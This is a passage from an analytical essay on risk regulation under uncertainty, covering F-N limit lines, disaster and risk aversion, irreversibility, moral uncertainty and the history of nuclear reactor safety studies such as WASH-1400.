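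Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials*, simulated runs of 100 trials in which the chance of success was equally likely to be 25% or 75%. When the computer redrew the chance before every trial, the results matched those for a known 50% chance. When it kept the same chance for a whole run, the results fell into two clusters, around 25 and 75 successes.

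Risk estimates for hazards that look separate can share an error. If toxicologists use the same method to extrapolate from high doses to low ones for all 10,000 additives, and that method is wrong, they may underestimate the risk from most of the additives at once. Correlated steps cause a similar problem in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### Repeated use of one device

Uncertainty about one risk can also affect many uses of the same device. Suppose a device's probability of failing each time someone uses it is one in 10 million with probability 99%, and one in 1,000 with probability 1%. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is

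0.99 × [1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰] + 0.01 × [1 − (1 − 10⁻³)¹⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 0.64%.

If the average risk were known to apply, the chance of a failure would be 1.0%, so the uncertainty lowers that chance by more than a third.

The expected number of failures is about 0.01 in both cases. If the average risk applies, a device that fails once will hardly ever fail again, so the chance of at least one failure is almost equal to the expected number. If the risk is uncertain, nearly all the expected failures come from the 1% chance of a bad device. A bad device has a 37% chance of no failures in 1,000 uses and a 26% chance of two or more. Repeat failures add to the expected number but not to the chance of at least one failure.

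The gap widens with further use:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure, average risk known | Chance of at least one failure, risk uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.64% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 2.0% |

After 10,000 uses, a bad device has almost certainly failed and a good one probably has not. If a good device could never fail, the uncertain figure would never exceed 1%. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) state the general result that the probability of surviving any amount of use is never lower than the probability that the system has no dangerous fault.

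The comparison holds the average risk fixed. In practice, admitting a doubt usually raises the average, so the comparison doesn't show that ignorance makes a device safer. An engineer certain of the one-in-10-million figure would put the chance of a failure in 1,000 uses at 0.01%. Admitting the 1% doubt makes that chance 64 times higher. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives a similar example, in which assessors are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but allow that it might fail once in 1,000. The average could then be as high as one in 100,000. Proving a figure even lower than one in a billion, with the same 99% confidence, would hardly change it.

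### What people can learn from failure and survival

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the probability that the device is a bad one falls from 1% to 0.37%. The average risk of the next use falls from about one in 100,000 to about one in 260,000, although the device has not improved. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the estimated risk declines even when the true risk is constant, because survival is evidence against the higher rates. His example is a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life. The longer an atom has lasted, the longer you should expect it to keep lasting.

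Shared uncertainty makes a much larger toll possible, but it also makes gradual exposure much more valuable, because one failure is much stronger evidence of danger. If the device fails on its first use, the probability that it is a bad one rises from 1% to 99%, and a sensible operator stops using it. Suppose the new additive's manufacturer sells it to 10,000 people first and withdraws it if anyone dies of it. A dangerous additive would kill about ten of them and almost certainly be withdrawn, so the expected number of deaths across the whole programme falls from 101 to about 1.1. The same trial would barely reduce deaths from the older additive, because its risk is already known and a death would be no reason to withdraw it.

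The trial works only if the deaths come before wider sales begin and somebody recognises their cause. In a country where 1% of people die each year, about 100 of the 10,000 would die anyway, and ten more could easily go unnoticed.

Bishop and colleagues work out how fast a fleet of self-driving vehicles can grow on this principle. Suppose the operator is 92% sure that the design has no dangerous fault, and wants to be 95% confident of avoiding any mishap. If the fleet stays the same size, each month without a mishap justifies about five more months of operation. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, each month justifies only about one and a half more, because the larger fleet uses up the permitted mileage sooner. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar proposal for airliners. Test flights cannot show that a new type will be safe for its whole lifetime,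 but they may provide enough evidence to fly a small fleet for six months. If those flights are safe, they support the next six months.

Correction after failures also helps. Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that makers of critical software can claim better safety than testing alone would support, partly because engineers fix the faults that failures reveal.

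Some failures cannot be repaired. Myers calls these "one-way" catastrophes, such as a space station whose solar cells overheat and melt, so that restoring the cooling does not restore the power. The model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) stops at the first use of a civilization-ending technology. In such cases a second failure is impossible, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure, 0.64% in the device example, rather than the expected number of failures if use could continue.

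More importantly, caution during use no longer protects anyone. The operator can learn only from survival, and survival makes the next use look safer. Anyone willing to start will therefore be willing to continue, and the only result that would make them stop is the disaster itself. Splitting 1,000 uses into ten careful stages of 100 leaves the chance of disaster at 0.64%. To reduce it, the operator needs other evidence before the fatal use, such as laboratory tests, near misses or smaller failures with the same cause. The same is true of an additive that takes 20 years to kill, if everyone has eaten it by then.

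### Whether the spread of outcomes should count

If nobody can run a trial, the new additive and the older one give each person the same risk and have the same expected toll. They differ only in the spread of possible tolls. We can use probability theory to calculate how large that difference is, but not to decide whether it is a reason to choose the older additive.

Myers points out that the spread of possible outcomes changes a decision only if the value of an outcome is not proportional to its size. Someone who thinks 10,000 deaths are exactly 10,000 times as bad as one will be indifferent between the additives, while someone who thinks they are more than 10,000 times as bad will choose the older additive and accept about 100 deaths. This is not obviously the kinder choice, since the new additive offers a 99% chance of sparing nearly all of those people.

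Existing formulas for weighing large accidents do not settle the matter. Since the mid-1970s, analysts have ranked F-N curves with formulas containing a parameter they called "risk aversion". Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, showed that these formulas are risk neutral and leave out uncertainty about how often accidents happen. They instead contain disaster aversion, which counts one accident that kills N people as worse than N accidents that kill one each. Bedford proposed a formula with a separate parameter for each attitude. The distinction matters here because neither additive would cause a disaster in this sense. Even 10,000 deaths from the new one would happen separately, in different homes, so a person who objects to the spread has to explain why a large total is worse than the sum of its deaths even when no single accident is large.

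## Whether larger harms call for stricter limits or greater confidence

People who want more safety from an activity that could kill a thousand people than from one that could kill ten may want a lower limit on the probability of an accident, or greater confidence that the probability is below the limit. Expected loss alone can justify the lower limit, but requiring greater confidence as well needs a further premise.

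### What expected loss already implies

Suppose a regulator accepts 0.001 expected deaths a year in return for an activity's benefits. If the only possible accident would kill one person, the limit on its probability is 1 in 1,000 a year. If it would kill 100 people, the limit is 1 in 100,000, and if it would kill 1,000, the limit is 1 in 1 million. The limit gets stricter even though the regulator counts every death equally and gives no extra weight to large accidents.

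A lower limit already requires some extra confidence, because doubt about a model can raise the mean estimate of risk. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that their model is wrong and the true probability is 1 in 1,000 a year. That possibility adds 1 in 100,000 to the mean. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the addition hardly matters. If the limit is 1 in a million, the addition alone is ten times the limit, and the engineers must reduce their doubt from 1% to less than 0.1%. A regulator who compares the mean with the limit therefore doesn't need to require this extra confidence separately.

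The disputed claim is that larger harms call for more confidence than this. Take a works whose accident probability has an error factor of ten, and three regulators who all start from a limit of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 100 people:

| Rule | Highest median allowed if 100 would die (per million) | Highest median allowed if 1,000 would die (per million) | Times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
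| Mean below a limit that falls in proportion to deaths | 3.8 | 0.38 | 10 |
| Same limits, with 95% confidence for 100 deaths and 99.9% for 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.013 | 76 |
| Same confidence, but the limit falls with the square of deaths | 1.0 | 0.0013 | 760 |

The number of deaths rises tenfold from each row to the next. The regulator in the middle row had already set a limit ten times lower, so if they also raised the required confidence because 1,000 deaths are so much worse than 100, they counted the size of the accident twice. The regulator in the bottom row may have counted it three times. Adjustments that address different concerns don't double count, but the regulator then has to say what those concerns are.

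British practice could make the mistake of counting an accident's size twice. Operators must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* cites legal guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". If the limit on accident frequency also fell faster than deaths rose, the size of the accident would affect both the limit and the cost test. HSE has been less strict in enforcement. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that HSE's policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the concern is purely societal, though it asks operators to take cheap measures voluntarily.

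### British and Dutch limits on large accidents

Regulators who set a limit for accidents of every size usually draw it as a straight line on the F-N graph. The frequency of accidents that kill N or more people must not exceed C/N^α, where C sets the height of the line and α its slope. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is 1, and a hundred times rarer if it is 2.

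TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the Dutch line for chemical plants and similar sites as C = 1 in 1,000 with a slope of 2. HSE published only a single point, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths, so the British column below assumes a slope of 1.

| Deaths (N) | British point extended with slope 1 | Dutch line | Times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
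| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

The two limits are used differently, which explains some of the gap between them. HSE will not tolerate a risk above its point. Dutch authorities treat their line as a reference and may accept a site above it, but they must justify accepting any site, whether it is above or below the line.

The slope of 2 is much stricter on large accidents than it looks. If a Dutch site's only possible accident would kill ten people, the line allows at most 0.0001 expected deaths a year. If that accident would kill 1,000 people, the limit is 0.000001. A death in the larger accident therefore counts 100 times as much.

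A Dutch committee on flood defences proposed a national rule that leads to the same slope. It limits the expected number of deaths a year plus k times the standard deviation, with k = 3. For rare accidents, the standard deviation is much larger than the expected number. If 1,000 independent sites each have a probability p of an accident that kills N people, the standard deviation is about N√(1,000p), so p must fall with the square of N to keep it below a fixed value. Setting the national limit on the sum at 3 gives p ≤ 0.001/N², which is the Dutch line.

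A government that minimised the rule's score would rather let one person die for certain than accept a 20% chance that the same person dies. The certain death has a standard deviation of zero and scores 1, while the 20% chance has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so it scores 1.4. The rule gives sensible results for the rare accidents it was meant for, but it cannot explain in general why large accidents are worse.

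### Why limit lines give inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) objected to limit lines of any slope in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, because whether a site passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it.

The invented plant from the first section shows the effect. It has accidents that kill one, ten or 100 people, and it passes because its curve touches the British line in the table at one death and at ten but never crosses it. Its expected deaths are about 0.02 a year. A second plant has only one possible accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year. This plant fails because its curve is just above the line at 100 deaths, although its expected deaths are only 0.011 a year. The line's slope of 1 is supposed to be neutral about accident size, yet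 the plant that passes kills nearly twice as many people on average as the one that fails.

Evans and Verlander thought inconsistency was the more serious fault. If two sites are each just tolerable, they should also be just tolerable when a regulator assesses them together against the sum of their limits. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a counterexample with a limit of 1/N. One system has accidents that each kill ten people, at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that each kill 100 people, at a rate of 0.01 a year. Each system exactly meets its limit, so each scores 1.

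For the pair, the limit is 2/N. Accidents that kill ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year, and the limit at ten deaths is 0.2, so the score is 0.55. At 100 deaths the score is 0.5. The pair therefore has almost half its allowance left, even though each system is exactly at its limit when assessed alone. If every accident became 1.8 times as frequent, each system would fail alone but the pair would still pass. An operator could exploit this by applying for one permit for both systems instead of two separate permits.

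Evans and Verlander recommended assigning each accident a disutility, a number for how bad it is, and minimising the expected total. The expected totals for two sites can then be added together, which removes the inconsistency. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can assign them a disproportionately high disutility.

### Disaster aversion and risk aversion in Bedford's formula

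Analysts usually set the disutility of an accident that kills N people at N^α, multiply it by the accident's frequency, and add up the results for all sizes. They called α "risk aversion", but Bedford found that the formula is risk neutral and that an α above 1 expresses disaster aversion instead. Because the frequency is only a multiplier, two accidents of the same size are exactly twice as bad as one, and replacing an uncertain frequency with its mean never changes the result.

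Bedford's replacement separates the two attitudes. A simple formula of this type (an illustration, not Bedford's own) is

score = E[(Σ Nᵢ^α)^β],

where Nᵢ is the number of deaths in each accident over some period, α is the disaster aversion and β the risk aversion. With β = 1 it is the old formula. Consider three industries that each expect 100 deaths over the next few decades, with accidents occurring independently once their rate is given:

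| Industry | Disaster aversion only (α = 2, β = 1) | Risk aversion only (α = 1, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten accidents expected, ten deaths in each, rate known | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| The same accidents, but the expected number is equally likely to be one or 19 | 1,000 | 19,100 |
| One accident expected, 100 deaths, rate known | 10,000 | 20,000 |

With disaster aversion only, the score squares the deaths in each accident, so one large accident is ten times as bad as ten small ones. Uncertainty about the rate makes no difference. With risk aversion only, the score squares the total death toll, and the industry with the uncertain rate scores 74% worse than the one with the known rate.

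Bedford's distinction therefore matches the two claims at the start of this section. Disaster aversion justifies a limit that falls faster than deaths rise, but gives no reason to want more confidence than the mean requires. Risk aversion about the total can give such a reason, but not for every catastrophe. If a single accident either kills everyone exposed or never happens, the score is its mean probability multiplied by a fixed number, whatever α and β are. Uncertainty about the probability then affects the score only through the mean, as in the explosion example in the previous section.

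### The case for disaster aversion

Large disasters can do harm beyond the deaths they cause. If a flood kills a third of a town, the survivors may lose their school, their hospital and most of the people who would have helped them recover, whereas the same number of deaths spread over a country would leave every town working. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this argument on a larger scale, comparing a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain deaths of 200. The expected toll is the same, but he would deal with the larger threat first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

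The main objection to disaster aversion is that it can lead to more deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) reports in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* that Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues thought officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. Spending a safety budget on preventing rare large accidents may save fewer people than spending it on road safety, and it is hard to explain to the families of road victims why deaths in separate accidents should count for less.

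Defenders can answer that they are counting the ruined town, not valuing its dead more highly. This answer works for harms that an analyst can identify, roughly measure and add to the loss directly, but it doesn't support a general rule such as squaring the number of deaths. That rule would give the same weight to a landslide that kills 200 neighbours and an airliner crash that kills 200 people from many different places, even though the crash destroys no town.

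Dying together is sometimes the better outcome. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, but if they all fly together and crash, hardly anyone will be left to grieve. The US President and Vice President travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use both cases to show that the preference for traveling together or apart depends on the situation.

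Regulators often say that the public is disaster averse. The NRC wrote in 1975 that people appeared to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. Most survey results suggest the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the option with the wider spread of possible deaths. In three they preferred the narrower spread, and the other three results were mixed.

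In 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the accidents that kill one. In a 1995 survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger's 2010 study of road accidents estimated that the badness of an accident rises with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so an accident that kills 100 people is only about 48 times as bad as one that kills one.

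There are exceptions. In a 2006 study by Itaoka and colleagues, people were averse to large accidents when the subject was nuclear power. Twenty-two senior French officials were also averse to large accidents, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been considering more than the number of deaths.

I would take these surveys as good evidence against the claim that the public demands a slope of 2, but as weak evidence about what the slope should be. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and small changes in wording could reverse them. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose the certain outcome when it was described as 200 people saved, but 78% rejected it when it was described as 400 deaths. People may also fail to feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 10,000, in which case their answers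 reflect that limitation rather than a considered value.

The surveys also say very little about confidence, because the researchers stated the probabilities as known facts.

### The conflict between avoiding disasters and sharing risk equally

A policy that makes large accidents less likely can also make risks less equal. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that the two aims conflict if individual risks are independent. The reason is visible in the variance of the death toll. If person i has a probability pᵢ of dying, then

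Var(deaths) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ².

The expected toll is Σ pᵢ. For a given expected toll, the variance is greatest when everyone faces the same risk, because equal risks minimize Σ pᵢ².

Suppose 100 people are in danger. If one of them must die so that the other 99 live, the toll is exactly one. If each instead takes an independent 1-in-100 risk, the expected toll is still one, but there is a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Someone who cared only about avoiding large tolls would sacrifice the one person. In a 1982 study, 100 of 118 people approved of the sacrifice, but in a later study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk.

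Keller and Sarin also asked 53 people how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. All but one person chose equal doses, and almost everyone judged them fairer. Ten deaths are expected either way, but the variance of the toll is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones. A dislike of large tolls therefore favors the unequal option, but it would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh even a slight concern for fairness.

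This result limits what disaster aversion can justify. Moving a chemical works from a city to a village reduces the number of people an explosion could kill but places the whole risk on the villagers. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that a policy can achieve only one of three aims: minimizing deaths, equalizing risks or avoiding catastrophes. That is too pessimistic for some decisions, since a stronger storage tank can serve all three. The aims conflict when the expected number of deaths is fixed and the only question is who bears the risk.

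Aversion to the total toll also makes the value of preventing one death depend on unrelated deaths. If the badness of a year's deaths is the square of their number, preventing a miner's death counts for 1 in a year with no other deaths, but for 2,001 in a year when a flood has killed 1,000 people elsewhere. Rheinberger and Treich note that every welfare formula sensitive to catastrophe has this feature, and that many scholars regard it as a problem. Anyone who relies on Bedford's second parameter to justify extra confidence has to accept this feature or explain why only some deaths belong in the total.

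### Aversion to uncertainty

A dislike of unknown probabilities is a more direct reason to demand confidence. Its defenders can argue that a decision-maker who doesn't know the odds should not rely on an average alone, and that this caution should increase with the stakes.

Whether the required confidence grows with the size of the harm depends on the formula. In the version of ambiguity aversion that Borgonovo and colleagues present, replacing one possible death with N possible deaths has the same effect as multiplying the aversion λ by N. Nichols and Zeckhauser's chemical B, for example, has a 5% chance of carrying a 1-in-1,000 risk of cancer and is otherwise harmless. For a regulator with λ = 100 who treats each cancer as a death, the adjusted risk is 5.2 in 100,000 if one person is exposed, barely above the mean of 5 in 100,000. If 100 people are exposed, it is 70 in 100,000 per person,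 close to the worst case of 100 in 100,000. The regulator therefore requires far more confidence when more people are exposed, even though the evidence and the regulator's attitude to ambiguity are the same.

However, a different formula removes the effect. Suppose the regulator squares the expected deaths under each possible risk, takes the average and then the square root. Chemical B's adjusted risk is then 2.2 in 10,000 per person whether it threatens one person or a million, because N cancels. Both formulas penalize uncertainty, but only the earlier one penalizes it more when the harm is larger. Aversion to uncertainty therefore justifies stricter limits for larger harms only if that aversion should grow with the stakes, a premise that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

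An appeal to human nature cannot justify extra caution when the odds of a catastrophe are uncertain. Rheinberger and Treich point out that, in experiments, people tend to prefer unknown odds to known ones when they face losses and unlikely events, such as rare catastrophes.

Linnerooth-Buyer suggests that people may object to a single chance event deciding something for a whole group, rather than to the size of the toll or the lack of knowledge. She compares three risks to 1,000 people, each with one expected death. In the first, each person separately faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. In the second, there is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk. In the third, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies. People may prefer the first because each person "spins his own wheel of fortune". She finds this preference easier to defend morally than a dislike of large numbers.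 However, it is a reason to obtain consent or give people more control, not to require greater confidence, because raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would still leave a single chance event deciding for the whole group.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

A regulator who approves something irreversible gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. This supports extra caution when uncertainty is high, even if the mean risk is no higher.

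The two food additives from the previous section are each expected to cause about 101 deaths. Suppose each would also prevent food poisoning, saving ten lives a year for 30 years, and that once deaths from the additive appeared, a ban would no longer help. Approving either one now would save 300 lives and cause about 101 deaths on average, a net gain of about 199 lives.

Now suppose that a year of tests would show whether the new additive is dangerous. If it is safe, which the toxicologists are 99% sure of, the delay reduces the gain to about 289 lives. If it is dangerous, the regulator bans it and nobody dies. The average gain from waiting is therefore 286 lives, compared with 199 from approving it at once. For the older additive, whose risk is known, waiting reduces the gain from 199 to 189. Delay is justified for the new additive because its risk is uncertain, and its mean risk alone would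 not justify waiting.

Critics of such delays point out that the deaths of people whom a delayed product would have saved are also irreversible. The example includes ten such deaths, and waiting is still better, but only because the tests are informative. If no test could tell a safe additive from a dangerous one, the delay would lead to ten deaths and no new information, however irreversible the additive's harm. Irreversibility is thus a good reason to postpone a decision while useful research is under way, but it does not justify permanently requiring 99.9% confidence.

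### Loss of public trust

When officials call an accident a one-in-a-million event and it then happens, people may stop believing them about other risks, and might refuse a vaccine or ignore an evacuation order. A study that Rheinberger and Treich cite found that people living near a nuclear plant in China rated the risk of an accident there as much higher and less acceptable after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

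This argument supports both stricter limits and greater confidence. A large accident frightens people even if the risk estimate was right, and counting the resulting harm as part of the loss lowers the limit. An accident that reveals a badly wrong estimate does additional damage, because it shows that the regulator did not know what they claimed to know. This additional damage is a reason to require greater confidence, since it depends on the chance that the true risk is far above the stated one.

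The objection is that a regulator should not accept more deaths to protect its own reputation. Research for HSE also found less public demand for special treatment than one might expect. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) found that people dread dying in train accidents and public fires, but that the low probability of such deaths roughly cancels the dread when people trade one risk against another. The report recommended the same value for preventing a death in all the settings studied, £1.38 million in 2004 prices. One contributor, Michael Spackman, added that the scale of an accident may matter more to people as citizens, or to the media, than it does to people thinking about their own safety.

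Lost trust can itself kill people, as when they ignore a sound warning. But publishing the whole range of the estimate is a less burdensome way for a regulator to protect trust than requiring a higher confidence level. If the risk then proves to be at the top of the range, the regulator will not have promised otherwise. Extra confidence is justified only to the extent that honesty about the uncertainty would fail to protect trust.

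### Loss of future generations

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later lives. The judge Richard Posner valued the loss from extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think even this figure is far too low.

If extinction would prevent 99 future lives for every person alive at the time, and each life counts equally, the loss is 100 times as large as the deaths alone, so the limit on its probability should be 100 times lower. The physicist Adrian Kent counted future lives in this way when he proposed risk limits for particle colliders. Because extinction is all-or-nothing, the larger loss justifies a lower limit but no separate confidence requirement. Meeting such a low limit can require very high confidence,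 but only because the mean probability must stay below it.

Some people reject the premise because someone who never exists has not lost anything. Defenders of the premise reply that, by this reasoning, it would be no worse for humanity to end painlessly than to continue for a million years in good conditions, which most people find hard to believe. A regulator who cannot decide between these views, and sees a 10% chance that future lives count fully, could multiply the 99 future lives for each person alive today by 0.1 and treat the total loss as about 11 times the present population.

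### Uncertainty about which principle is right

That compromise treats uncertainty about a moral question like uncertainty about an accident rate. Its defenders call the approach maximising expected choiceworthiness. They score each option under each moral theory, weight the scores by how likely each theory is to be right, and choose the option with the highest total. Van de Poel (2025) argues in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that this is the wrong way to decide which risks are acceptable.

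He lists several principles that a regulator might be unsure about. A risk may be acceptable if its benefits outweigh its expected harms, if the people exposed have consented, if it is part of a fair system that works to their advantage, or if someone can reverse, repair or compensate for the harm. These principles have no common scale, so the weights in the calculation have no clear meaning.

His example is a government choosing whether to impose a lockdown in a pandemic. The government gives 30% credence to utilitarianism, 50% to a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable and 20% to a libertarian theory. Its choice depends on how it combines these views. With one set of invented scores, a full lockdown has the highest weighted total. If the government uses only each theory's ranking of the options, it chooses a partial lockdown. If it tries to avoid the worst result under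 any theory, it chooses no lockdown.

Van de Poel also objects that the calculation does not give the people at risk a reason to bear that risk. A regulator can justify a plant to them by saying that they consented to it or that it makes society better off, but not by saying that it had the highest weighted score. Defenders could reply that voters accept an election result because of the procedure, without agreeing on the reasons for it. Van de Poel answers that one official's credences in moral theories lack the democratic authority of an election.

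The same difficulty would arise with F-N lines. A regulator equally drawn to slopes of 1 and 2 could draw a line with a slope of 1.5. At 1,000 deaths, this line would be about 32 times stricter than a neutral line, with a slope of 1, that starts from the same point at one death, and nobody would have a reason for that figure. Van de Poel would have the regulator look for a position that fits both their principles and their judgements about particular cases, and revise either when they conflict. For example, the regulator might keep a slope of 1 and add the cost of a ruined town wherever an accident could ruin one.

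This makes it easier to see which concern lies behind each adjustment, and so harder to count the same concern twice. But two regulators could each reach a coherent position and still set limits a hundred times apart.

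## Debates over safety margins in nuclear power, industry and spaceflight

Nuclear regulators had to decide how safe a reactor should be before any commercial reactor had suffered a severe accident. Under their first method, designers chose a "design-basis accident", the worst accident they considered credible, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. They then calculated whether the plant could survive it, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions to provide a safety margin. The method did not require anyone to estimate how likely that accident, or a worse one, was.

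In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that if a reactor lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling and containment building also failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure.

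F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued in 1967 that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed plotting each possible release of radioactive iodine against its expected frequency, and requiring every point to fall below a limit line. A release ten times as large had to be about 30 times rarer. Farmer's line was a forerunner of the F-N limit lines in the previous section, but it used the size of the release instead of the number of deaths. Beattie (1975) later calculated the highest risk that any member of the public would face from a reactor that met Farmer's line, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

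Farmer's method covers every accident that analysts can think of, but they have to calculate how often each would occur. Someone had to show that such calculations were possible for a whole reactor.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full attempt was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. His team began with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree that branched according to whether each safety system then worked. To find the probability that a system would fail, they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. They could then use records of component failures to estimate that probability, even for a system that had never failed.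 Finally, they considered 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather conditions and populations.

| Event | Estimated probability, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| About 3,300 early deaths, the worst case | 1 in 1 billion |

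The worst case Rasmussen's team considered would have killed about as many people as Brookhaven's, but its estimated probability was a thousand times lower than the one from the earlier poll. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, and its numbers of early deaths by a factor of four.

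Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both past critics and past defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They were sure that an uncertainty factor of five was too small, though they could not say by how much, and they could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Some of the data were very sparse. Rasmussen's team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences between them.

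Lewis and colleagues criticised, for example, how Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the reactor core, which they have to do to shut it down. The chance that any one rod fails was about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures have a cause that stops all three, it is one in a million. Rasmussen's team didn't know which model was right, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

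Taking the square root hid most of the effect of model uncertainty. Someone who thinks the two models are equally likely should take the mean of their estimates, which is about one in 2 million, 500 times the team's figure. Even someone who gives the pessimistic model a probability of only 1% gets one in 100 million, ten times the team's figure.

Critics also complained that the study gave medians, which some readers mistook for means. Lewis and colleagues thought this should not have been a major issue, because a reader who knows the spread of a lognormal distribution can calculate one from the other. But they distrusted the study's estimate of the spread. If the median probability of a core melt is 1 in 20,000 a year, the mean is about 1 in 12,000 with an error factor of five, but about 1 in 2,400 with an error factor of 30. So if the median was right, understating the uncertainty also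 understated the risk.

The median may have been wrong too. Science Applications, Inc. compared the Lewis Committee's review with those of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bands were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but concluded that the mean was most likely 12 times too high. By then reviewers accepted that the uncertainty was larger than Rasmussen's team had claimed, but they disagreed about where the middle of the range was. They could not settle this from experience, because no core had yet melted in a commercial reactor of this type.

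In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. For example, its staff could use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. When comparing nuclear power with other risks, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and how hard it is to have high confidence in estimates of risks far lower than experience could confirm. Tom Murley, who later directed the NRC's reactor regulation, recalled in an NRC history that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

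Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human errors as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to them. One accident is weak evidence about a probability, but this one suggested that analysts could find a plant's weak points without knowing its overall risk to within a factor of ten. But the ranking of dangers was also open to doubt, since Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

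### The American safety goals

A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state how much risk it would accept. The NRC's 1986 policy statement set two general goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity.

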